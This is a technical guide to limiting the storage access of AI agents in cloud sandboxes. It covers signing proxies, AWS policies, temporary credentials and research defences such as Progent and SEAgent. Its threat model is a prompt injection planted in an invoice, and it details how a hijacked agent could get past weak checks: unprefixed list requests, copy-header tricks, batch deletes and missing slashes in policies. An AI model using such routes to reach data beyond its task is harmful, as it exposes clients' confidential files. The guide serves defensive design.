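Cloudflare says its credential proxy intercepts all outbound S3 requests, signs them with the real credential and forwards them. It does not state in either guide that the proxy also enforces the mount's prefix or its read-only setting. If the proxy only signs and forwards requests, a hijacked agent could fetch client 43's contract through it, as it could through LangSmith's proxy with a broad role. The dummy key, which Cloudflare calls useless outside the proxy, would not prevent this, because the agent's requests go through the proxy.

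The guides don't discuss bindings either. A binding names a single bucket, so it should at least keep the agent out of the account's other buckets. Within the bucket, the prefix and the read-only setting appear only as mount options.

Cloudflare's proxy may well enforce both the prefix and the read-only setting. An operator can check in a few minutes by running a script inside a sandbox that mounts `client-042/` read-only. Without using the mounted directory, the script should request a file under `client-043/` and try to upload one to `client-042/`. Both requests should fail with errors. The test has to run on a deployed sandbox because Cloudflare synchronises files differently in local development.

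Cloudflare also lets customers check requests themselves by writing outbound handlers, functions that run outside the sandbox and can log, change or cancel each web request the sandbox sends. In version 1.0 of the sandbox software, the customer's Worker signs each storage request for a mounted bucket, according to Cloudflare's *Sandbox SDK 1.0*. The older version gets security fixes only until 31 December 2026, so many of its users will soon be rewriting this code anyway.

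A handler can also serve files without accepting S3 requests. Cloudflare's *Connect to Workers bindings* describes sandboxes that send a plain web request to a made-up host name, and the handler answers it from the customer's storage. The consultancy's handler could accept only a file name, add `client-042/` in front of it and return that object. This is very easy to check, but the agent loses the mounted directory because s3fs and Mountpoint can't use this interface.

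Cloudflare's engineers seem to have restricted access even further for backups. Navigara's *sandbox-sdk* (2026), which reproduces messages from the project's code history, includes one from September about saving a directory to R2. According to that message, the container can reach only the object used by the current backup or restore, and loses access when the operation ends. Unlike a backup program, an agent searching for contract terms doesn't know in advance which object it needs.

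### Vercel's signing proxy, step by step

Vercel's second example is for customers who run untrusted code or keep several tenants in one bucket, separated by prefix. The consultancy separates its clients' files this way. Suppose its bucket is called `consultancy-docs`, and the agent opens client 42's contract.

1. Mountpoint runs without a credential and sends an unsigned request to `s3.amazonaws.com`. The bucket and the key are both in the path, `/consultancy-docs/client-042/contract.txt`.
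2. The sandbox's firewall allows only that address, and it forwards the request to a function that the consultancy has deployed on Vercel.
3. Vercel's library verifies that the request came from one of the consultancy's own sandboxes and gives the function the sandbox's ID. Without this step, anyone who found the function's address could have requests signed.
4. The function decides whether this sandbox may make this request.
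5. The function exchanges an identity token from Vercel for a temporary AWS credential, so it stores no permanent key. It signs the method, host, path, query and a selection of headers, and sends the request to S3.
6. S3 checks the signature and the permissions of the role behind it, then returns the file through the function to Mountpoint.

In the published code, step 4 is only a comment. Vercel says the example forwards each request unchanged and tells customers to add their own authorisation, such as restricting each sandbox to its own prefix. If a developer copies the code without replacing the comment, the proxy protects the key but gives every sandbox access to all 30,000 files.

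The function has to look up each sandbox's client in a table that the agent can't change. It can safely use the ID that Vercel's library supplies. If it took the client's number from a header set by the sandbox, a hijacked agent could send another client's number.

Every request passes through the function with its object key, so the function can also record which files the agent opened. S3 Files does not record this. The function could also block further requests after the agent has opened, say, 50 different files. It should count distinct keys rather than requests, because mount software may fetch one large file in several pieces.

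### What the function has to check

Vercel's comment suggests checking the path, where an ordinary read has its key. Other S3 operations name objects elsewhere in the request.

| Operation | Method and path | Where the request names objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read, upload or delete one object | `GET`, `PUT` or `DELETE` on `/bucket/key` | Path |
| List objects | `GET` on `/bucket` | `prefix` in the query |
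| Copy an object | `PUT` on `/bucket/new-key` | New key in the path, source in the header `x-amz-copy-source` |
| Delete many objects | `POST` on `/bucket?delete` | Keys in the body |

If the developer writes a rule that the path must begin with `/consultancy-docs/client-042/`, the mount stops working. Mount software has to list files to display a directory, and the path of a list request contains only the bucket, so the rule blocks the request. The obvious fix is to make an exception for that path, but this creates two security holes.

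The agent can now send a list request with no prefix and get the names of every client's files. S3 returns up to 1,000 names at a time, so 30 requests list the whole bucket. Names such as `client-117/merger-draft-3.docx` can be worth stealing even without the files' contents. A batch delete request uses the same path as a list request and can include up to 1,000 keys in its body. If the function's role allows it to delete objects, the agent could empty the bucket with 30 more requests.

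A hijacked agent can get around even the original rule by copying files. Suppose it asks S3 to copy `client-043/contract.txt` to `client-042/notes.txt`. The request path is the destination, which is inside client 42's folder, so the check passes. Vercel's sample signs every header that begins with `x-amz-`, including the one that names the source. If the role behind the function can read the whole bucket and write to client 42's folder, S3 makes the copy, and the agent can read client 43's contract through its own mount. It could copy the other 29,850 files in the same way, with one request each.

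The check must also cover the bucket name, both in the request path and in the source of a copy. Otherwise, if the role can read the consultancy's payroll bucket, the agent could read any object there whose key passes the prefix rule.

It is easier to list what the function permits than to chase everything it should refuse. The contract task needs two kinds of request:

- `GET` or `HEAD` (which fetches only an object's details) on a path that begins with `/consultancy-docs/client-042/`
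- `GET` on `/consultancy-docs` as an ordinary list request, with a `prefix` that begins with `client-042/`

The function rejects everything else. The sample accepts five methods because Mountpoint uses `PUT`, `POST` and `DELETE` for writing. For a read-only task, the developer can remove those three, which blocks uploads, copies and batch deletions. The second rule must allow only ordinary listings, because other queries on the same path can return the bucket's settings or the names of old versions. The function should also check the path in the same decoded form that it signs. Otherwise, a key containing `../` might pass the check in one form and reach S3 in another.

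Even with these rules in place, the operator should set the prefix option on the mount. Otherwise Mountpoint tries to list the whole bucket, and the function rejects the request.

### An AWS policy for one client

S3 can do most of this checking itself. It works out what a request does, then checks the credential's permissions. For a copy, it requires permission to read the source and write the new object, and for a batch deletion, it checks each key separately. An operator who puts the limit in the credential doesn't have to reproduce that logic in a function.

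The consultancy could attach this policy to the role behind the mount:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::consultancy-docs/client-042/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::consultancy-docs",
      "Condition": {
        "StringLike": { "s3:prefix": "client-042/*" }
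      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement permits reading any object whose key begins with `client-042/`. The asterisk matches any further characters, including slashes, so the permission covers subfolders. The second statement permits listing only when the request is limited to names under that prefix.

Listing needs its own statement because S3 treats it as an operation on the bucket. If an administrator writes `consultancy-docs/client-042/*` as the resource for `s3:ListBucket`, the rule matches nothing and every listing fails. Someone fixing this in a hurry may also remove the prefix condition, which lets the agent see the names of all 30,000 files. Leaving out the list permission isn't practical either, because according to Mastra, its file system starts by listing one name under the prefix and won't start with only read and write permissions.

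With a `StringEquals` condition whose value is `client-042/`, the agent can list the top of the client's folder but none of its subfolders, because their prefixes are longer. If the bucket is encrypted with a key from AWS's key management service, the role also needs permission to use that key. The sample policy in LangChain's *sandbox mounts* leaves out this permission.

None of these failures exposes a file, and the agent's error messages will lead somebody to fix them. Granting too much access produces no error messages. AWS adds up the permissions in all the policies attached to a role, so if the role already has a general policy for reading S3, adding a narrower one still leaves the agent able to read the whole bucket.

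### The missing slash

Omitting the final slash from a prefix is another silent error. If the consultancy had numbered its folders from `clients/1/` to `clients/200/`, and an administrator had written `clients/17*` instead of `clients/17/*`, the policy would also have matched `clients/170/` through `clients/179/`. The consultancy's actual folder names all have three digits, which gives it some protection against this mistake.

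| Pattern in the policy | Clients it matches | Readable files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `clients/17/*` | 1 | 150 |
| `clients/17*` | 11 | 1,650 |
| `clients/1*` | 111 | 16,650 |

For client 1, one missing character gives access to more than half the bucket. Fixed-length numbers prevent this overlap, but `client-042*` would still match a `client-042-litigation/` folder that the firm created later to keep sensitive papers separate.

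Copying the prefix from the mount option into the policy can introduce the error. The final slash is optional in Cloudflare's software, and one of its examples uses `/users/user-123`. That may be harmless in a mount, where the software can treat the value as a directory, but in a policy the same string followed by an asterisk also covers `user-1234`. Cloudflare also requires a leading slash, which S3 keys normally don't have, so a policy that includes it would match no files. Mastra adds the final slash before it sends a request.

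The operator can test for the missing slash by requesting a file from a folder whose name begins with the same characters as the allowed one, such as `clients/170/`. A test with client 42 would pass even if the slash were missing.

### What one client's folder still exposes

With the correct policy, the agent can read 150 of the 30,000 files, or 0.5%. Those 150 files are client 42's whole folder, and the 130 that the task doesn't need may include bank details, legal advice and staff records. If the folder has subfolders, the policy can allow only the ones the task needs. For example, if the 20 files needed are all in `contracts/` and `invoices/`, which hold 60 files between them, allowing only those two prefixes reduces the number of files the agent can read from 150 to 60.

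Longer prefixes can also make an injection less likely, which limits on reading usually don't do. If an attacker had planted instructions in a newsletter under `client-042/correspondence/`, an agent restricted to contracts and invoices would never open it. A longer prefix doesn't help against instructions in the supplier's invoice, because the agent has to read it.

### Buckets arranged by date or file type

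Prefix scoping depends on files being named in a way that matches the task. Many companies file by date, since programs that save reports or logs can easily use the current month as a folder name. If the consultancy had done this for five years, it would have 60 monthly folders of 500 files each, and a typical folder would contain two or three of client 42's files.

If the 20 files the agent needs fall in 12 different months, the narrowest set of prefixes that includes them covers 6,000 files belonging to all 200 clients. With the invented figures from earlier, the expected loss for each planted document is then $3,000, compared with $75 when the bucket is arranged by client. The date layout would suit an agent that reviews everything from March. Arranging the bucket by file type would be worse for the contract task, because the agent would need access to `contracts/`, which holds every client's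 most sensitive terms.

AWS policies allow an asterisk in the middle of a pattern. If the keys looked like `2026/03/client-042/contract.txt`, the resource `consultancy-docs/*/client-042/*` would permit reading client 42's files in any month. But to find the files by browsing, the agent would have to list `2026/03/`, which returns the names of other clients' folders. The pattern also matches `client-042/` at any depth, so if client 43's team had made a subfolder with that name for correspondence about client 42, the agent could read that too.

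### Alternatives to a prefix

Tags work with any layout. An administrator can give each S3 object up to ten tags, and a policy can allow reads only where, for example, the tag `client` has the value `042`. Tags don't filter listings, so an agent that browses the mount sees every file's name but gets an error when it tries to open most of the files. Somebody also has to tag 30,000 objects correctly and make sure agents can't change the tags, since changing a file's tags can change who is able to read it.

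S3 access points are named entry points to a bucket, each with its own policy. (S3 Files uses the same term for entry points to a file system.) They let the consultancy write 200 short policies instead of one very long bucket policy, which makes mistakes easier to find. But each policy must still select files by prefix or tag, so access points don't help if the bucket is arranged by date.

A separate bucket for each client makes the boundary much harder to get wrong. The policy covers a whole bucket, so a missing slash can't widen it, and a list request returns only that client's file names. This also suits Cloudflare's bindings, which grant access to a whole bucket at a time. The consultancy would have to move its files once, maintain 200 buckets, and change any program that searches across clients. A firm that is just starting to store client documents should probably use separate buckets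 from the beginning.

For the narrowest access, a trusted program outside the sandbox copies the 20 files into a new prefix, such as `agent-input/task-0817/`, and the agent's credential covers only that prefix. A policy that names each of the 20 objects gives a similar result without copying, but AWS limits a policy's length, so this suits tens of files at most.

| Method | Files the agent can read | File names it can list | What it requires |
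| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix for the client | 150 | 150 | Keys arranged by client |
| Tag for the client | 150 | 30,000 | Correct tags on every object |
| Bucket for the client | 150 | 150 | 200 buckets |
| Staged copies | 20 | 20 | A way to choose the files first |

The program that stages the copies should delete them when the task ends, or they will become a second, less orderly archive. A bigger drawback is that a contract may refer to an amendment that nobody staged. The agent then has to ask for the file, and something outside the sandbox has to decide whether to provide it.

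The step that selects the files must not follow instructions in them. A search by file name, date or document type meets this requirement, though it may miss a contract saved as `scan0041.pdf`. A second model that reads all 150 files to pick the relevant ones would probably choose better, but it would also read the supplier's invoice, and the text planted there could cause it to include the bank details.

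## Temporary credentials on AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and Cloudflare R2: access for one task

After someone chooses the files for a task, the storage service has to enforce that choice. An operator can arrange this with a per-task credential, which covers only the objects and operations for that task and then expires. A trusted program outside the sandbox should request the credential. Google calls such a program a token broker and describes it as a server in a private network that gives other programs tokens with narrower access than its own.

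For the contract task, the consultancy's broker could work as follows.

1. An employee starts the task and picks client 42 from a list. The broker finds the 20 files by name and document type.
2. The broker fixes the objects, the operations (listing and reading) and the lifetime, say one hour.
3. It uses its own broader credential to request a temporary one with those limits.
4. It passes the temporary credential to the mount software, and only then does the agent start.

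The limits are in place before the model reads any documents, so the supplier's invoice can't influence those limits. If the agent asks for more access later, it may be following instructions in the invoice, so the broker should treat the request as untrusted. The agent's machine also needs an identity with no broader storage access than the task's temporary credentials, because a hijacked agent could use that identity instead.

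### The overlap of two AWS policies

On AWS, the broker calls AssumeRole, which returns a temporary credential for a role. The broker can include a session policy in the call. According to AWS, the session then has only the permissions that both the role's policy and the session policy allow. By contrast, attaching a second policy to the role can only add permissions, unless that policy contains a deny rule.

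| Role's policy permits | Session policy permits | The session can |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the whole bucket | Reading `client-042/` | Read 150 files |
| Reading the whole bucket | Reading and deleting in `client-042/` | Read 150 files |
| Reading `client-043/` | Reading `client-042/` | Read nothing |
| Reading the whole bucket | (none attached) | Read 30,000 files |

The last row shows a risk that is easy to miss, because session policies are optional. If a bug in the broker omits the policy, AWS returns a working credential for the whole bucket and the task runs normally.

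Session tags are safer. The broker attaches a tag such as `client=042` to the session, and the role's own policy permits reading only the folder that matches the tag. If the broker omits the tag, the policy should match no folder and the agent should get an error. One role can serve all 200 clients without a separate policy for each.

A bucket policy can also grant permissions. If it grants them to the role, the session policy still limits what the agent can do. If it grants them to the session itself, AWS adds them after creating the session, and the session policy doesn't limit them.

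An ordinary repair could cause this. A session's identifier ends in a name that the broker chooses. Suppose the broker names every session `agent`, and an administrator fixes an access error by giving that session's identifier permission to read the whole bucket. Every later task would share the identifier and could read all 30,000 files, even with a correct session policy. A different name for each task, such as `task-0817`, would confine the mistake to one task. An explicit deny rule in any of the policies would override the extra permission.

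### A session policy for 20 files

The one-client policy from the previous section works unchanged as a session policy. For the 20-file task, the broker replaces the folder in the first statement with a list of objects. The third entry below stands for the other 18.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": [
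        "arn:aws:s3:::consultancy-docs/client-042/contract.txt",
        "arn:aws:s3:::consultancy-docs/client-042/contracts/2024-03-amendment.pdf",
        "(18 more objects)"
      ]
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::consultancy-docs",
      "Condition": {
        "StringLike": { "s3:prefix": "client-042/*" }
      }
    }
  ]
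}
```

The agent can still list all 150 file names, but S3 denies requests to read the other 130 files. Using the invented figures from earlier, the expected loss for each planted document falls from $75 to $10. The real saving is probably smaller, because the 20 files the agent can still read include the contracts.

According to AWS's *assume_role*, a session policy can have at most 2,048 characters, and AWS doesn't raise this limit on request. This limits how many objects the policy can list. Without spaces or line breaks, the policy above has about 240 characters of fixed text, and each object adds the length of its key plus 33 characters for the bucket's identifier and punctuation.

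| Average key length | Objects that fit |
| --- | --- |
| 23 characters, as in `client-042/contract.txt` | 32 |
| 40 characters | 24 |
| 80 characters | 16 |

The 20-file policy therefore fits if the keys average 40 characters but not if they average 80. An asterisk in a key can shorten the list, but it may also match files that nobody selected. If the broker instead copies the files to `agent-input/task-0817/` and permits only that prefix, the policy takes about 300 characters for any number of files.

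A session policy within the 2,048-character limit can still fail, because AWS compresses the policy and any tags into a binary format with a separate size limit. AWS's *How do I resolve the "PackedPolicyTooLarge" error* explains the resulting error. Each successful reply includes the percentage of the separate limit in use, so a developer can see how close ordinary tasks come to it.

### LangSmith's mount-scoped roles

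With a mount-scoped role, LangSmith generates the session policy from the mounts' buckets, prefixes and read-only settings. The policy limits every AWS request that LangSmith's proxy signs, so S3 would return an error to the script that altered client 42's contract despite a read-only mount.

According to LangChain, the operator confines the role to the mounts by putting it in the mount's own authentication settings. A configuration that puts the same role in the sandbox's general AWS settings looks similar but does not confine it to the mounts.

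LangSmith works with prefixes, so the simplest way to set up the 20-file task is to mount the prefix that holds the staged copies. If many mounts or long names push the generated policy over 2,048 characters, LangSmith does not create the sandbox. This is better than dropping part of the policy, which might give the agent more access than the operator intended.

A mount-scoped role can't use AWS's key management service unless the operator names an encryption key in the mount's settings. Without that setting, the agent can't read files encrypted with one of the service's keys, even if the underlying role could. Naming the key also makes the policy longer.

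LangSmith assumes a role in the customer's AWS account, so the role's trust policy has to allow this. The policy should do so only when the request includes the customer's workspace number, which LangSmith supplies. Without this condition, another LangSmith customer who learned the role's name might be able to have LangSmith use the role for their own sandbox. LangChain tells customers not to remove the condition.

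### S3 Access Grants

S3 Access Grants can replace the policy-writing part of a broker. An administrator first creates a grant, which gives an identity read, write or read-write access to a bucket, a prefix or a single object. A program then calls GetDataAccess to request a credential. AWS's *Request access to Amazon S3 data through S3 Access Grants* explains that the service checks for a matching grant, calls AssumeRole and returns the temporary credential.

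The program specifies the data it wants as the target, but by default the credential covers the whole matching grant. To limit the credential to the target, the program has to set the `privilege` option to `Minimal`.

| Grant | Target | Privilege | Files in reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `consultancy-docs/*` | `client-042/contract.txt` | Default | 30,000 |
| `client-042/*` | `client-042/contract.txt` | Default | 150 |
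| `client-042/*` | `client-042/contract.txt` | Minimal | 1 |

The request in the first row gives the agent access to more than a single contract, which a developer who reads only the request might not realize. Granting too little access is easier to notice. If the developer sets `Minimal` and requests `client-042/` without an asterisk, the credential covers only an object with exactly that name, which probably doesn't exist.

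According to AWS, each Access Grants request takes one target, so 20 scattered files would need 20 requests and 20 credentials. A mount normally uses one credential at a time, so Access Grants is more useful for one client's folder or a folder of staged copies.

The program that calls GetDataAccess also chooses the privilege. If the consultancy let the agent make that call under its own identity, a hijacked agent could request the default privilege and get access to everything the grant covers. The grant should belong to the broker's identity, which the agent can't use.

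Access Grants can also combine an employee's access with an application's. When both have grants that cover the target, AWS applies the narrower one. If a partner at the consultancy has access to every client's folder but the contract application has a grant only for client 42, the credential covers only `client-042/`.

### Google's access boundaries and OAuth scopes

Google Cloud exchanges an ordinary access token for a narrower one. The broker sends the token with a credential access boundary, which is a list of up to ten rules. According to Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview*, each rule specifies a bucket and the maximum permissions the new token can have there. An optional condition limits the rule to certain object names.

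For client 42, the rule would let the agent view only objects in `consultancy-docs` whose names begin with `client-042/`. As on S3, the condition must separately check the prefix in list requests, or the agent can't browse the folder. One of Google's examples uses the prefix `customer-a` without a trailing slash, which would also match `customer-ab/`.

The new token works only for Cloud Storage. In Unit 42's experiment on Vertex AI, the default credential also gave read access to restricted software images. A boundary would have limited a stolen token to the buckets in its rules.

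LangSmith instead limits Google mounts with an OAuth scope, `devstorage.read_only` for read-only mounts and `devstorage.read_write` for writable ones. Neither scope restricts access to particular buckets. If the service account behind the mount can read the consultancy's documents, payroll and backups, a read-only token can read all three, whichever bucket the sandbox mounts.

The read-only scope blocks writes, including those sent directly to Google's storage service. To limit reading as well, the consultancy needs a service account whose own permissions cover only client 42's files. With 200 clients, it would need many such accounts or have to keep changing the permissions of one shared account, which would interfere with tasks running at the same time.

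### Azure's signed links

Azure Blob Storage uses a shared access signature (SAS), a signed string that a program adds to a storage address. Azure calls a bucket a container and an object a blob. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* recommends signing the SAS with a key obtained through a Microsoft Entra identity, because the storage account's permanent key is easier to compromise.

The broker requests this signing key, which lasts up to seven days, and then creates signatures locally. Each signature includes the resource, an expiry time and letters for the permitted operations, such as `r` for reading and `l` for listing. As with an AWS session policy, an operation is allowed only if both the signature and the permissions of the identity behind the signing key allow it.

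A signature can cover one blob, a whole container or, if the storage account has a hierarchical namespace, a directory. A hierarchical namespace makes folders real objects rather than prefixes in blob names. Without one, the consultancy can't limit a signature to client 42's folder. It would need a signature for each file or a separate container for each client.

Operators who mount storage have more reason to use a separate container. E2B mounts Azure storage with either the account's permanent key or a SAS for the container, and the operator writes the chosen credential into a configuration file. The SAS is much safer because it expires and covers only one container. But if that container holds all 200 clients' files, the agent may still be able to read them all.

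Anyone who obtains an ordinary SAS can use it. An operator can restrict it to certain IP addresses, though Microsoft says this fails when the client runs in the same Azure region as the storage. Microsoft also offers, in public preview, a SAS that only a named Entra identity can use, according to Petri's *User-Bound User Delegation SAS in Azure Storage*. A thief would then need that identity's credential too.

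### Exact files on Cloudflare R2

R2's temporary credentials cover one bucket, and Cloudflare's *Temporary credentials* shows how to limit them to prefixes, exact objects or both. To grant access to the 20 files, the broker can send Cloudflare their object keys with a read-only setting and a lifetime of 900 seconds, without writing a policy.

A mount complicates this because it has to list the directory. R2 applies its list of paths to the whole credential, so adding `client-042/` to allow listing would presumably let the agent read all 150 files. AWS avoids this problem by granting reading and listing in separate policy statements. On R2, the consultancy could put the 20 files under their own prefix, or give the agent a download tool with the exact keys instead of a mount.

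For finer control over operations, such as letting an agent fetch objects but not list them, the broker has to sign the credential itself instead of requesting it from Cloudflare. Signing locally also avoids a network request for each credential, but it requires the parent token's secret key, which must stay outside the sandbox.

The four providers compare as follows.

| Credential | Limit by prefix | Limit by operation | Lifetime | Early revocation |
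| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS role session | Yes | Yes | 15 minutes to 12 hours | Deny rule for a session or role |
| S3 Access Grants | Yes | Read, write or both | 15 minutes to 12 hours | Deny rule; deleting the grant may not be enough |
| Google access boundary | Yes, with a condition | Yes, by role | Short, usually about an hour | Through the service account's permissions |
| Azure user delegation SAS | Only with a hierarchical namespace | Yes | Up to 7 days | Revoke the signing key or change its owner's permissions |
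| R2 temporary credential | Yes | Yes; single actions need local signing | Up to 7 days | Revoke the parent token |

### Cancelling a credential early

If someone notices a theft before a temporary R2 credential expires, the operator can cancel the credential immediately by revoking its parent token. This also stops every other temporary credential made from that token, so the consultancy could use a different parent token for each client. Revoking client 42's token would then leave the other clients' credentials working.

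Revocation is slower on Azure. Revoking the signing key invalidates every signature made with it, but Microsoft warns that Azure caches keys and permissions, so a signature may keep working for a while. On Google Cloud, removing the service account's access to the bucket should stop the narrowed token, along with every other token that relies on the same permission.

An AWS credential remains valid until it expires, but AWS checks its permissions on every request. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* therefore recommends denying the credential's permissions. A deny rule can match a session's name or its source identity, a label that nobody can change once the session starts. If the broker sets a different name or source identity for each task, an administrator can block task 817 without stopping the consultancy's other agents. The change may take a few minutes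 to take effect.

AWS's console also has a button that revokes all permissions from a role's existing sessions. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* says the revocation affects all the role's users but not sessions that start more than about 30 seconds after the click. If LangSmith automatically renews the hijacked sandbox's credential a minute later, the mount works again. The operator should stop the sandbox first, or remove LangSmith's permission to assume the role.

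With S3 Access Grants, it can be hard to tell which role to block. In the AWS forum thread *Temp credentials still valid despite deleted the s3 access grant*, a user reported deleting a grant halfway through a credential's one-hour lifetime and adding a revocation rule to their own role, but they could still list and read the files until the hour was up. Someone replied that deleting a grant only stops new credentials from being issued, and that the rule might have been slow to take effect or had the wrong timestamp.

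Another likely explanation is that a rule on the user's own role doesn't affect the credential, because S3 Access Grants obtains it by assuming a role that the administrator registered for the storage location. A deny rule on the registered role or the bucket should work. This is one user's report, but an operator can repeat the test in a few minutes.

### What a short lifetime buys

Cutting a credential's lifetime from an hour to 15 minutes does little against a thief who acts at once. A thief copying 30,000 files an hour, the rate used earlier for a home connection, could still take 7,500 files in 15 minutes.

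| Credential covers | Copied in 15 minutes | Copied in 1 hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole bucket | 7,500 files | 30,000 files |
| Client 42 | 150 files | 150 files |
| The task's 20 files | 20 files | 20 files |

Client 42's folder takes 18 seconds to copy and the 20 files take less than three, so even the shortest AWS credential lasts far longer than either copy takes. If a thief tries to copy the whole bucket, that credential expires with three-quarters of the files still uncopied, but only because the connection is slow. On a connection ten times faster, the thief could copy everything in six minutes.

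Expiry is much more useful against later theft. An agent might print its credential in a debugging log, and the consultancy might keep that log for years. If an attacker found it a month later, a temporary credential would have expired, but a permanent key could still give access to the bucket, including files that clients had added since.

Automatic renewal removes part of the benefit of short-lived credentials. LangChain says LangSmith renews a role's credential whenever AWS requests need it, even after a sandbox stops and resumes. A hijacked agent therefore keeps its access for as long as the sandbox can run.

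The consultancy can avoid this by setting a deadline for the task as well as the credential. The broker deletes the sandbox when the contract summary is finished, or after two hours at most. If LangSmith can't renew a credential, the mount works only until the current one expires and doesn't fall back on a permanent key.

### Long tasks and static credentials

A credential that isn't renewed can expire in the middle of legitimate work. If an agent takes three hours and its credential lasts one, the mount starts returning errors after the first hour. The agent might then summarise the 12 contracts it has read without making clear that it couldn't read the other eight. The broker should check for storage errors before it accepts the summary.

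An AWS role can allow sessions of up to 12 hours, but the limit falls to one hour when a program already running under one role uses it to assume another, as a broker hosted on AWS normally does. For a task that takes longer than an hour, the broker has to issue new credentials, and the mount software must be able to accept them.

Temporary credentials are harder to use with some mounts because the mounts don't renew them. Mastra can refresh credentials for its own storage calls, but when it mounts a bucket in an E2B or Daytona sandbox, it passes only fixed values, so something outside the mount has to replace them. Modal, a platform for running code in the cloud, accepts temporary AWS credentials but doesn't renew them, according to Modal's *Cloud bucket mounts*. The customer has to update the stored secret before the credentials expire.

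A permanent key won't expire in the middle of a task, but anyone who steals it can keep using it. Modal offers a better alternative. It proves its identity to AWS with short-lived tokens and assumes a role that the customer specifies. The mount setting takes only the role's name, with no session policy for the task, so the role itself must have narrow permissions.

The contract task does not need to renew its credential if a program copies the 20 files to the sandbox's disk in the first minute and then disconnects the storage. The model can keep working on the copies for three hours after a 15-minute credential expires. If the agent reads the planted instruction in the second hour, it can still leak those 20 files, but it cannot fetch others from storage.

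LangSmith also fixes a sandbox's mounts when it creates the sandbox, so a hijacked agent can't persuade anyone to widen the mount during the task. But if the agent later needs a file outside the mounted folder, the operator has to create another sandbox with different mounts or have a trusted program copy the file into the existing one. A new sandbox also needs the agent's notes and drafts, and if the agent has already read the supplier's invoice, those notes may contain the planted instruction.

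## Experiments with least-privilege agents: what tight permissions cost

An agent that needs a file outside its permissions has to stop, continue without it or ask for more access. If this happens often, operators will loosen the limits, so a fair test of least privilege counts completed tasks as well as blocked attacks. Several research groups run such tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024.

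AgentDojo gives an agent everyday tasks in four simulated settings: a bank, the messaging service Slack, a travel service, and an office workspace with email, calendars and a cloud drive. Some tool outputs contain instructions planted by an attacker. The benchmark measures how many of the users' tasks the agent completes and how often it carries out the attacker's task.

### Progent: a policy that only shrinks without approval

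Shi, He and colleagues (2025) test Progent, a program that checks every tool call against a set of rules before the call runs. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may take, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules and revises them as the agent works. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email.

1. The rule-writing model sees only the user's request and the available tools. It allows a search for that one email.
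2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding permission to read emails and post messages. This widens the policy, so somebody has to approve it.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the posting rule to that name. Progent applies this change automatically.
4. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the text fools the rule-writing model, it may propose permission to send email. That would widen the policy again, and the approver can refuse.

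Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to determine whether an update widens the policy. A new policy takes effect automatically only if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. A swap counts as widening, so a change from `client-042/` to `client-043/` would need approval even though the number of readable files stays the same.

The researchers used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the rules, with these results on AgentDojo.

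| Set-up | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every widening approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Careful human review of the initial policy and every widening | 0% |

Automatic approval represents a user who accepts whatever the agent asks for. It still did better than a fixed initial policy, probably because most updates tightened the rules and only 6% widened them. On ASB, another benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate tools.

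According to Shi and colleagues, agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it, with at most a marginal drop on some models. Agents completed more tasks when the policy was updated than when the initial one was kept, so a fixed policy does make them somewhat less useful. The researchers report no figures for time or money. Progent calls a model after each tool call to check whether the policy may need an update, and if so, calls it again to generate the new rules. An agent that makes 20 tool calls could therefore trigger up to 41 extra model calls, including the one for the initial policy.

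For the consultancy, the main weakness of the AgentDojo test is that the researchers let the agent use all non-sensitive, read-only tools freely. The results therefore mostly concern limits on sending, paying and changing things, and offer little help in estimating how much limits on reading would hinder the agent. The test also used GPT-4o, which was easy to hijack by current standards. Claude Sonnet 4, a later model, followed 6.8% of the attacks without Progent and 0.5% with it.

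### MiniScope: finding the smallest set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses an optimisation program to choose permissions instead of leaving the choice to a model. It groups tool calls by the OAuth scopes that services already define, and treats a scope that supports more tools as broader. The agent submits a plan, the program finds the smallest set of scopes that covers it, and the user approves any scope not yet granted. The user's credentials stay outside the agent.

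The researchers tested MiniScope on requests that a language model generated for ten real applications, including Google Storage, Google Drive and Dropbox. They measured how small the permissions were, how much delay the system added and how often it interrupted the user, but not attack success. MiniScope added 1–6% to response time. When language models chose the permissions instead, proprietary models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open-source models 20–34% of the time. The extra model calls cost an estimated $0.063 per request.

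MiniScope does not block a malicious call that falls within a scope the user has approved, and scopes are a poor fit for storage. Reading one contract and reading 30,000 files use the same tool, so a ranking by the number of tools can't distinguish them. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) likewise criticises scopes for covering a kind of operation and not the particular things it applies to, and instead derives permission for specific operations from the user's request. It reports that this method admitted every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call on AgentDojo and in one deployment of the agent OpenClaw. The perfect score is encouraging, but it comes from the developers' own benchmarking, and independent attackers would be a harder test.

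### SEAgent: fixed rules about what may follow what

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) test SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework whose rules the agent can't change. SEAgent labels each tool by how sensitive it is and whether its output comes from a trustworthy source, and records the path information takes through the agent. One of its four standard rules blocks sensitive write or execution tools when untrusted outside text has triggered their use. Another stops an agent that has read private data from emailing it out.

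The researchers wrote SEAgent's rules. A language model proposed the labels, and people corrected them. On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced attack success from 39.14% to 0%. The InjecAgent benchmark includes attacks in which the agent collects private data and emails it out. These attacks succeeded 43–46% of the time without a defence and never with SEAgent.

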